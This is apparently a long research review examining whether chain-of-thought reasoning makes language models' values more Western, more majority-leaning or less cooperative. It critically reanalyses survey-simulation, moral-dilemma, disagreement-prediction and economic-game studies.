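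On average, both a friendly and a combative tone pushed the models toward self-expression and secular values. Reasoning would push them in roughly the same direction if it made their answers more WEIRD. Researchers who add an instruction to think step by step could therefore mistake an effect of its wording for an effect of reasoning.

Larger and newer models lean the same way. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, asked Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer as a typical person, and its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. When asked to answer as someone from a particular country, the model gave answers that were closer to that country's position but didn't reach it. Its answers also varied much less than people's, and many of the 2,000 simulated respondents sampled for each prompt had the same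 position on the map.

Models' advice shows a similar lean, with some exceptions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* scored advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist) and compared it with a score based on each country's survey answers. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which were more individualist than Americans' on this measure. The advice was also slightly more deferential than the survey answers on whether to challenge a manager.

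These gaps are rough. Two other language models did the scoring, and their scores correlated at only 0.575. The gaps also compare advice to one person with a population's general attitudes. These could differ even in a human adviser, since someone who disapproves of divorce may still tell an unhappily married friend to leave.

Most of these studies, including studies of reasoning models, can't show what reasoning does to the answers because they don't compare the same model with and without it. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 agreed about equally well with each of the six countries it matched best, and concluded that the model gives an average cross-country view. Such a view would be closer to a majority default than to a WEIRD one. But the study didn't include a version of the model that answers directly, so it can't show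 whether reasoning produced that view.

### Direct answers against chains of thought

In the most detailed comparison, Zhang and colleagues asked models 242 World Values Survey questions. The models answered directly in one condition, and in the other the prompt also included "Let's think step by step".

They scored the answers on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle with opposing values on opposite sides:

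- Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) stand opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation).
- Power and achievement (self-enhancement) stand opposite universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence).
- Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

Each survey question counts for or against one or more of these values. If a model gives several answers to a question, each answer counts in proportion to its probability.

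With reasoning, average scores rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning favours self-enhancement and conservation and leaves openness and self-transcendence largely unaffected.

On the cultural map, Western populations are on average less attached to religion and obedience and more attached to autonomy. In Schwartz's terms, a WEIRD shift should therefore raise self-direction and lower tradition and conformity. A move toward conservation is a change in the opposite direction, and achievement isn't distinctively Western. Of the changes the paper quantifies, only the rise in hedonism fits the WEIRD account reasonably well.

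The paper's summary doesn't fit its numbers very well either. Power, a self-enhancement value, fell. The largest rise was in hedonism, which is not a conservation value.

The changes are also small. If no value moved by more than hedonism did, the average profile moved by less than 0.18 in total (0.056 times the square root of ten), whereas the closed-source models in the study were 0.98 from the worldwide human average on the same kind of scale. Individual models may have moved further in directions that cancelled out in the average. The paper shows four models in detail (GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama2-13B-Chat), and none of them is a reasoning model.

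Zhang and colleagues also report that reasoning moved instruction-tuned models toward human norms, meaning the worldwide average rather than a Western one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they report an angle of 9.2 degrees from the human direction. This angle is hard to interpret because they define it in the methods section by the line from the model's position to the human average, but treat it in the results section as the direction of the change that reasoning causes.

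Models also reacted less strongly to their circumstances when they reasoned. The researchers set each question in situations that varied economic conditions, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, with five levels of each. A table records how far each of ten values moved under each of these four pressures. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, fell from 1.58 without reasoning to 1.39 with it. This is a 12 percent drop, although the paper reports it as 8 percent.

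Sensitivity to economic conditions, norms and hierarchy fell by 10 to 14 percent, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13 percent. If all these percentages use the same measure of size, the overall drop of 12 percent means that sensitivity to risk started at no more than about 6 percent of the squared total.

Lower sensitivity makes a model's values more stable when someone pressures it, but a model that reacts less to social norms may also adapt less to its user's society. This result concerns how much a model's values move, not which population's values they resemble.

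*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which has models play survey respondents, comes closest to directly testing how the amount of reasoning affects survey answers. It compared minimal with high reasoning in six configurations of recent models and measured each change in standard deviations. Even with nothing changed, repeating the survey gave differences of about 0.09 standard deviations.

| Model | Average change with high reasoning |
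|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.16 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning version | 0.08 |

Only the first two are clearly beyond noise, and the changes in GPT-5.4 were inconsistent in direction. The reasoning version of Grok reasons whatever the setting, so it works as an accidental control. The fidelity of the simulated answers rose in three of the six and fell in the other three, which is poor evidence for a common pull of any kind. But fidelity to real respondents doesn't measure closeness to Western ones, and a model could lose fidelity by moving in any direction.

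*SocioBench* (2025) also compares thinking modes, using questions from the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running cross-national survey. It too scores models on how accurately they simulate respondents. Madur's comparison of reasoning on and off used moral scenarios without accompanying country data.

Few direct tests exist, and none of those described here turns reasoning on and off in the same model to measure whether its survey answers move closer to those of Western countries than to those of others. The WEIRD version of the claim is the least tested of the three. A proper test would not be hard to run, using the ten map questions, a thinking mode that can be switched on without changing the prompt, many samples, and several wordings to show whether the shift is larger than the effect of tone.

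Even that test would cover only what models say about their values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-4o's stated values with the values its actions expressed. The two matched 45.1 percent of the time when the model answered quickly and 42.2 percent when it reasoned first. The drop is small, but it means a shift in survey answers may not carry over to a model's actions.

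### Telling countries apart

A model with a generic default may also fail to distinguish between countries. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested for this by asking models to act as robots deciding whom to help first. In one scenario, during a hotel evacuation, the robot can go first to three wheelchair users or to one. In others, it must choose between a younger and an older person, or between a higher-status and a lower-status person.

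Four models each responded to nine scenarios, which were adapted for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico and written in the local language. The human comparison data come from the Moral Machine, not the World Values Survey. People in all four countries tend to prefer saving more lives, but the strength of that preference varies. On a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0.

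For each pair of countries, the audit checks whether the model favours the larger group more often in the country where people favour it more strongly. It does the same for age and status. The score, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four countries make six pairs, so nine scenarios and four models give 216 pairs for each type of prompt, and each type adds something to the one before.

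| Prompt | Tau | Right minus wrong, out of 216 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.051 | +11 |
| Names the country | +0.051 | +11 |
| Also asks for step-by-step reasoning | −0.079 | −17 |
| Also gives worked examples for the country | +0.319 | +69 |

The models did barely better than chance with the plain prompts and slightly worse than chance with a bare instruction to reason. Ties also affected the result. With the plain prompt, 59 percent of the answers were fixed, meaning a model made the same choice in all 100 samples. Two countries with the same fixed answer count as a tie, which is neither right nor wrong. Step-by-step reasoning cut the share of fixed answers to 27 percent, so the models began to rank countries they had treated alike, often wrongly.

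In this experiment, reasoning widened the spread of answers, contrary to what the majority default predicts. Ng and Kasneci count answers as well calibrated if they vary, lean the same way as people's answers and order the countries correctly. Step-by-step reasoning produced the most of these, 22 out of 144, compared with 12 out of 144 for worked examples. Reasoning seems to have made the models rely less on fixed rules without helping them work out which way each country leans.

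The worked examples contained hints about each country's preferences, such as "there is often a tendency to prioritize the many", chosen to fit its Moral Machine scores, so some improvement is unsurprising. Ng and Kasneci argue that the models did more than copy these hints, because the effect was so uneven. With examples, the share of answers that tracked the differences between countries rose from 31 to 81 percent on status and from 33 to 63 percent on age, but fell from 46 to 25 percent when the choice was between many people and few. Even direct instruction apparently did not overcome the models' tendency to favor the larger group. The gain in tau was also uneven, and GPT-4o's was no higher with examples than with the plain prompt.

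One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1, reasons under every prompt, including the plain one. Each combination of dilemma and setting is also represented by only one scenario, so some of these differences may come from the particular scenario rather than the type of dilemma.

### The language of the reasoning

One plausible source of a WEIRD effect is reasoning in English about a question asked in another language. If a model receives a question in Korean but reasons in English, it may draw on norms common in English text, and its answer could be more Western than it would have been without reasoning.

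Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested part of this idea. They took 847 everyday conflicts from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, and translated each set into the other language. They then instructed nine reasoning models to reason in English or Chinese and judge whether the person telling the story was in the wrong, covering all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

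In one of the stories, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when everything was in English and sided with them when everything was in Chinese. Standard tests can't show whether the language of the story or the language of the reasoning causes such a change.

Changing the language of reasoning moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts on the Reddit stories by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. The figures for the Chinese stories were nearly the same, at 6.9 and 3.3.

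These are net changes in the share of verdicts, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. For most models, changing the story's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and for some it flipped more. The flips caused by the reasoning language must therefore have gone more consistently in one direction.

Reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient, but that doesn't mean it brought them closer to Chinese opinion. Human labels put the narrator in the wrong in half of the Chinese stories. The models already did so in only 30 percent of cases on average, and most became even more lenient when both story and reasoning were in Chinese. They applied much the same priorities, but less strictly. Li and colleagues estimated how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and equality weighed in each model's verdicts, and the ranking of these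 weights hardly changed between conditions (an average correlation of 0.88).

Several things besides culture could explain the shift. The Chinese chains of thought were about a quarter as long as the English ones, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts. The instruction also gave the model a persona, for example "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Some models ignored the request to think in English, and among those that mostly complied, the ratio between the two effects on the Chinese stories was 1.6 rather than 2. The size of the shift also varied widely between models, from over 20 points for Baidu's Ernie to under 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Every condition included reasoning, so the experiment shows that the language of the reasoning matters, but not whether reasoning moves a model away from its direct answer.

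If English reasoning does bring in English norms, an obvious remedy is to make the model reason in the user's language. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *MET* that the small model Qwen3-4B, by default, reasoned in the user's language when that was Chinese but almost never when it was Spanish, Korean, Hindi or Malay. Forcing it to reason in the user's language lowered its score on moral dilemmas by an average of 2.17 points out of 100.

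Training eliminated the drop in performance. The researchers had the model solve synthetic dilemmas, kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, and trained the model on it. The trained model reasoned in the user's language about 90 percent of the time without being forced, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original. In Hindi, however, the untrained model did best when it wasn't forced to reason in Hindi.

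The right answer in these dilemmas depends on the values of a described character, such as someone who prizes forgiveness after honest mistakes. The scores therefore measure how well a model applies the values it is given. A model could score well and still default to Western values when given none.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason in Japanese scored below a comparison model, Swallow, on two Japanese tests of moral and cultural judgment. The paper suggests that the model forgot some of what it knew about social questions because its training data was mostly mathematics, code and logic. If so, the lower scores come from the training data rather than from reasoning itself.

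### When the model is told the norms

Some evidence suggests instead that reasoning helps models adapt to other cultures. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as a person from each of 18 countries, with and without a written summary of that country's norms. A model wrote the summaries from the most common national answers to five questions on each topic. For example, the summary for American religion states that most Americans believe in life after death.

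The score compares a model's answers with the most common answer to each question in a given country. The distance between the two sets of answers is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The score is 100 minus this distance as a percentage of the largest possible distance, so 100 means that every answer matches. For example, if two questions have options from 1 to 4, and the country's answers are 1 and 2 while the model's are 1 and 4, the distance is 2, the largest possible distance is 4.24, and the score is 53.

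| Model | Without norms | With norms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 64.13 | 65.60 | 1.47 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 62.96 | 64.10 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 65.55 | 68.24 | 2.69 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary | 66.56 | 68.86 | 2.30 |

The reasoning models gained more in both pairs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are better at using cultural norms. But the advantage is only 0.33 points in one pair and 0.39 in the other, and the ordinary Qwen model still has the highest score in the table. The reasoning version of Qwen also wrote the summaries that all four models used, which may have suited it best. Each pair compares two differently trained models rather than one model in two modes. Without the norms, the reasoning model was ahead in one pair and behind in the other, so the results show no consistent pull away from national majorities.

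Wang and colleagues also tried to build the norms into the reasoning model. They had it write chains of thought with the norms in the prompt, then trained it on that reasoning with the norms removed. They then trained it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. The score rose from 65.55 to 66.90, compared with 66.20 for training on reasoning written without the norms. Putting the norms in the prompt still scored higher, at 68.24.

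The paper averages its scores over the 18 countries. Separate scores could test the WEIRD claim by showing whether the reasoning models do better on Western countries than on the rest.

One of its examples suggests that even this might not settle the matter. One survey question is whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, and most Americans say they would. Before the extra training, when the reasoning model answered as an American, it reasoned about empathy and compassion and answered that it wouldn't mind. Many readers would call that a liberal Western answer, but it moved the model away from the American majority. The surveys measure what Western populations say, while a model's reasoning may draw on ideals that those populations often don't share.

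## Predicting how human opinion divides

A model that defaults to the majority view should do worst on questions that divide people. To test this, researchers need many people's individual judgments of the same item, because an averaged label hides how people split. Some researchers ask a model to predict the split, while others ask for the model's own verdict many times and compare its answers with people's.

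Giving a verdict and predicting how people's verdicts divide are different tasks. A juror may know that the jury is split seven to five and still vote to acquit on every ballot. A model's consistent verdict may likewise reflect a settled view, but its prediction is wrong if it forecasts near-unanimity where people disagree.

### Two scores for a predicted split

Ni and colleagues worked with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a post is hate speech. Let *p* be the share of annotators (the people who label the data) who said yes to an item, and *q* the share that the model predicts. The two scores are:

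- Variance correlation = the correlation, across items, between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*)
- Distributional alignment = the average, across items, of |*p* − *q*|

A high variance correlation means that the model expects disagreement on the items where people do disagree. Distributional alignment measures a gap, so lower is better despite the name. The scores can rank two predictions differently, as in this example from the paper:

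| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average gap | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 40% | – | – |
| Prediction A | 40% | 33% | 7 points | −1 |
| Prediction B | 15% | 40% | 9 points | +1 |

People disagree more about item 2, where the variance is 0.240, than about item 1, where it is 0.221. Prediction A has the smaller average gap but reverses that order. Prediction B badly underestimates the disagreement on item 1 but correctly picks item 2 as the more divisive. (With only two items the correlation has to be 1 or −1, so a real test needs many more.)

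### Training on questions with one right answer

Ni and colleagues compared three reasoning settings: an RLHF model answering directly, the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt, and an RLVR model built on the same base model. They tested each setting at five model sizes, with and without worked examples. They obtained the predicted split in two ways, by asking for a percentage and by sampling ten answers and counting them, which made 60 combinations in total. The five datasets cover hate speech, preferences between chatbot responses, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online comments. Every prompt included an instruction to consider why annotators might disagree.

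Asking models for a percentage gave better predictions in almost every comparison, so the main results use that method. On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, RLVR models came closer to the human split than their RLHF counterparts in 18 percent of comparisons. Adding a chain of thought to the RLHF models improved their predictions on the same items in 70 percent of comparisons.

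The RLVR models did better on randomly chosen items, where people agree more often. They had the smaller gap in 62 percent of comparisons, but the better variance correlation in only 40 percent.

The table below averages the gap on the divided items over the five datasets and all model sizes, in percentage points.

| | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
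| RLHF, chain of thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| RLVR | 24.6 | 26.4 |

Two results suggest that reasoning itself does not draw models toward the majority. If it did, direct answers should have been best, and more reasoning should have made the RLVR models worse. Without worked examples, direct answers were worst. The researchers also made the RLVR models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait". Doing this once or twice made no significant difference on the divided items.

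The training is therefore the more likely cause, and Ni and colleagues suspect its rewards for single correct answers. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, R1's responses focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's responses considered people with different backgrounds.

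The experiment can't show which part of the training is responsible. Four of the five RLVR models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output, without any reinforcement learning of their own. They may have learned R1's tendencies from its text.

None of the settings did well on the divided items. The researchers chose items with a minority of at least a third, so always predicting 50 percent would miss by at most 16.7 points. The models missed by more than that, which means they often predicted too much agreement or picked the wrong majority. However, they didn't know how the items were chosen, and always predicting 50 percent would do badly on ordinary items.

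The form of the question also mattered. When asked for the single most likely label, RLVR models identified the majority better than RLHF models in 62.5 percent of comparisons. When asked for a percentage, they did better in only 36 percent. This is consistent with RLVR training, which rewards a model for settling on one answer.

Training can also reward a model for giving several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) note in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that later training often narrows a model's possible answers to one. They changed the reinforcement-learning objective so that a model reasons its way to a set of candidates. They were addressing problems such as medical diagnosis, not moral disagreement, but their method shows that reinforcement learning and reasoning don't have to produce a single answer.

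### What the chain of thought decides

Ni and colleagues did not compare the RLVR models with and without their own reasoning, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven open reasoning models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their questions come from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each item, for instance whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the probability that each model gave to each option before and after its chain of thought.

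Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3, this happened even on a dataset where reasoning made its top answer less accurate.

The researchers then gave each model chains of thought that other models had written. On one dataset, the choice of chain explained about 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 8.7 percent of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the choice of model reading the chain explained 83.3 percent. The reasoning determined which option the model ranked first, but the probabilities of the other options depended mostly on the model.

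The first eight of a chain of thought's ten segments explained 38 percent of the variation in accuracy, and this reached 99 percent only with the last segment. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a chain usually ends by stating its conclusion. The earlier text may contain more about how people disagree. *Threading the Needle* (2025) extracted the reasons for and against each option from chains of thought, and these reasons predicted human variation better than a model did when asked directly.

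This evidence counts against the idea that reasoning pulls models toward the majority view, but it has two limitations. Answering without a chain of thought is unusual for a reasoning model, which may make the "before" condition look worse than it should. The items also test how people understand sentences, and disagreement about values may work differently.

### More reasoning across twenty datasets

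*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that combines 20 datasets of human responses to moral dilemmas, economic choices, opinion surveys and other tasks, with participants from more than 130 countries. Instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) had to state what percentage of a group would choose each option.

The score is 100 × (1 − *D*/*U*). *D* is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the prediction and the human answers. *U* is the average of this distance over the dataset for a guess that gives every option an equal share. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as good as the equal guess scores 0.

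This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. If people split 60/40 and a model predicts 95/5, it misses by 35 points, while the equal guess of 50/50 misses by 10. Ten of the 45 models had overall scores below zero.

| Model | Change | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off to a 4,000-token budget | 40.80 | 39.46 |
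| GPT-4.1 | Direct to chain-of-thought prompt | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct to chain-of-thought prompt | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Two scores rose and two fell, all by less than 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that explicit deliberation is too rational to match people, who often answer by rule of thumb. That could explain why two scores fell, but not why the others rose. The average also covers very different tasks, including factual questions and ratings of jokes, so reasoning could help on some and hurt on others without changing the average much.

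Reasoning made more of a difference when models predicted the answers of a specific group, such as people of one religion or age range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance was 3.13 points worse for groups than for the general population with thinking off, and 4.61 points worse with it on. The gap was 1.27 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.79 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning may keep a model closer to a generic answer, or it may lead the model to exaggerate the differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report by Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), found both kinds of error in simulated survey responses, which exaggerated differences between subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

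Instruction tuning had a much larger effect than reasoning. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed and lowered them on the most divided ones. Some of this effect may come from the method, since the researchers asked tuned models for percentages but read the untuned models' predictions from token probabilities.

### Models' own verdicts

Takemoto (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* that reasoning models come closer to the average human preference when models make the choice themselves. Takemoto gave 75 model configurations thousands of Moral Machine crash scenarios and estimated how strongly nine factors, such as age, legality and the number of people, affected whom each model spared. The study treats each model's nine estimates as a point and measures its distance from the corresponding point for human participants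 as a whole.

A tenfold increase in model size reduced that distance by about 21 percent. Reasoning reduced it further, mostly in small models. If the regression measures size in billions of parameters, its coefficients imply that reasoning shortens the distance by about 31 percent at 1 billion parameters, by 10 percent at 100 billion, and not at all at around 640 billion.

The models' averages moved closer to people's, but we can infer little from this about how much their answers vary. A model could match all nine human averages and still answer each crash scenario the same way every time. The analysis also pools thinking modes with separate reasoning models. It adjusts for size, release date and model family, but other differences in training could account for some of the effect.

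In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how verdicts divide on individual dilemmas. They took 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour, and had a model rewrite them so other models would be less likely to recognize them. Each model judged a dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. The gap is the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share.

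The models' judgments were close to people's when people agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models. Even the best models often gave a single verdict on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Any consistent judge would produce a widening gap, though. The dilemmas fall almost evenly into five bands, from 50–60 percent agreement to 90–100 percent. A judge who always gave the majority verdict would miss by about 45 points in the lowest band and 5 in the highest, or about 25 on average. GPT-4o-mini's average gap was also 25 points. The GPT models missed by 34 points on the most contested dilemmas, less than 45, so they must have varied their verdicts on some of them.

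The study's reasoning models did about as well as GPT-4o-mini, with gaps of 23 points for o1 and 24 for o3-mini. The comparison is weak because these are different models, but it gives no sign that reasoning makes verdicts more uniform.

A wide gap is also not clearly a fault here, because the prompt told the model to act as an impartial moral evaluator, not to estimate what a crowd would say. Ni and colleagues draw a related distinction between predicting disagreement and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If 60 percent of annotators choose a label and that label counts as correct, a model with complete confidence in it has no calibration error, but its confidence would be a poor prediction of how people divide because the other 40 percent chose differently.

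Models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did, and a settled verdict doesn't fully explain the difference. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent for models and 5.5 percent for people.

Models can give more varied answers if the prompt gives them different values to judge by. The researchers drew sets of values from the human explanations for each topic and told the model to use a different set each time. The average gap fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best alternative, a panel of several models. On the most contested dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5. The method requires knowing in advance which values people bring to a topic, but the results suggest that the narrow range is a default that prompting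 can change.

### Reasoning toward one person's opinions

The strongest evidence against a majority pull comes from models that learn to predict a particular person's opinions. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each model was given some of the person's or party's answers to policy questions and had to predict the rest.

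In training, the model first imitated written arguments that led to answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote a short chain of thought and received a reward if its answer matched the person's.

One question was whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem". Llama 3.1 originally disagreed, arguing that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a right-leaning voter, it agreed, arguing that some inequality rewards hard work but that everyone should still have opportunities to improve themselves.

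The researchers scored predictions with macro-F1, which gives each answer option equal weight. Random guessing scores 50 on the Swiss questions and 33 on the others. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the score by 1.4 to 6.5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it by 2.1 points in the ninth. The best scores were 70.7 for the Swiss candidates and 45.4 for the American voters.

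The title slightly overstates the finding, because the models trained only by imitation also learned to write out reasoning. The gain shows the value of rewarding reasoning that reaches the person's answer, not the value of reasoning over answering directly. The result still helps explain why RLVR models do poorly on divided items. Reinforcement learning with a checkable answer can teach a model to follow an individual's views if those views supply the answer.

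Thinking mode can also help without such training. In *Synthetic Personalities*, turning it on raised the correlation between simulated and real individuals' answers by 0.073 for Qwen3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, with no significant change for Ministral 3. But *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that simulated respondents matched real people about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

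Berdoz and colleagues' models predicted right-leaning profiles less accurately, and often centrist ones too. To test whether political bias in the models was the cause, the researchers reversed all of the Swiss candidates' answers, which roughly turns a right-wing profile into a left-wing one, and trained new models on the result. Right-wing candidates became easier to predict and left-wing ones harder. Yet the reversed right-wing profiles still scored below the original left-wing ones, so political bias in the model may not be the whole explanation. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in simulated surveys, which were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

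Neutral answers accounted for some of the models' errors. Right-leaning American voters chose "neutral" most often, and the trained models identified that answer least reliably. Removing the neutral answers improved the scores of every group but left a gap between left and right. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found the same weakness in three models, which almost never predicted the neutral option on a vaccine question, although a quarter of respondents chose it.

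Some pull toward the middle remained even when the target was an individual's answers. On a map of Swiss politics, the models of right-wing candidates were to the left of the real candidates, while those of left-wing and centrist candidates were to the right. Any predictor that is unsure about a person tends to guess closer to the average, so reasoning need not be the cause. The researchers suspect the underlying model, because the shift was much the same when they replaced the arguments used for imitation with conservative ones.

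## Economic games played by models and by people

In many moral dilemmas, either verdict can count as a textbook answer. Economic games are easier to score because the payoffs determine what a selfish player should do, so a researcher can work out the selfish choice before running the experiment.

### Why a selfish player keeps the points

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player's final score depends on their own choice and on how many of the other three put their 100 points into the project.

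| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player keeps the points | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Player contributes | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |

Keeping the points is 50 better in every column, which makes it what game theorists call the dominant choice.

The answer changes if the player cares about the others. A player who contributes loses 50 points and gives each of the other three 50, so anyone who values another person's points at more than a third of their own should contribute. A utilitarian, who values everyone's points equally, always contributes. The textbook self-interested and utilitarian answers therefore conflict, which makes the game a useful check on the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. If that were true in general, reasoning should raise contributions.

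If the game is repeated and players can see what the others did last time, a contribution now may bring contributions later, so keeping the points is no longer dominant. But if everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish player should keep the points in that round, and by the same logic in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Li and Shirado's prompt described a single decision but called future interaction "uncertain", so it didn't rule out repetition.

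### The 2025 results

Five or six steps of reasoning were enough to cause most of GPT-4o's fall in cooperation from 96 to 33 percent. Cooperation also fell, by 57.7 percent, when the researchers showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. A request to answer again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, using 100 trials per game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players decides whether to give 100 points to the other, who receives double. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say.

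| Pair | Relation | Dictator game, average given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | Different models | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | Separate versions | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Different models, shared base | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Same model | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

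Only the Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning, and there cooperation fell by 4 and 6 points. The much larger falls come from the OpenAI and Google pairs. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share training data and algorithms because they were released close together, but differences in later training could explain much of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so not all models are generous when they answer directly.

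The researchers then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 players earned 740. These figures seem to be a group's combined gain compared with keeping all its points, a gain that can't exceed 4,000. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at about 58 percent and settled below 50 percent. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their group by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

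*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, while the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the game was based on.

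However, one reasoning model in that study contributed more when it reasoned more. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an average of 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run. At low and medium effort, it usually gave about half its tokens, but at high effort, 66 percent of its contributions were 15 tokens or more and 30 percent were 5 or fewer.

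Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the numbers describe superseded systems.

### One model, with and without written reasoning

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *The Memory Curse*. They had seven open models play repeated games against copies of themselves, either writing out their reasoning first or giving only a decision. In their public goods game, three players hold one point each, and the shared project multiplies contributions by 1.5. The prompt told models to maximize their own long-run payoff and put the chance of another round at 99 percent.

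The researchers also varied how many past rounds the models could see. The table shows the percentage of decisions to contribute.

| Model | No history: direct → reasoning | One past round: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 2.9 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100 → 3.8 | 97.0 → 90.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9 → 65.6 | 99.9 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 33.8 → 11.2 | 100 → 100 |
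| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0 → 4.2 | 43.1 → 46.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 → 0 | 85.7 → 72.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 → 8.2 | 0 → 0 |

Without any history, reasoning lowered contributions in five of the seven models, and in the two Llama models it nearly eliminated them. This is strong evidence that reasoning can cause the fall, because the weights are the same in both conditions. (The GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and a request for only a decision may not have stopped them from reasoning.)

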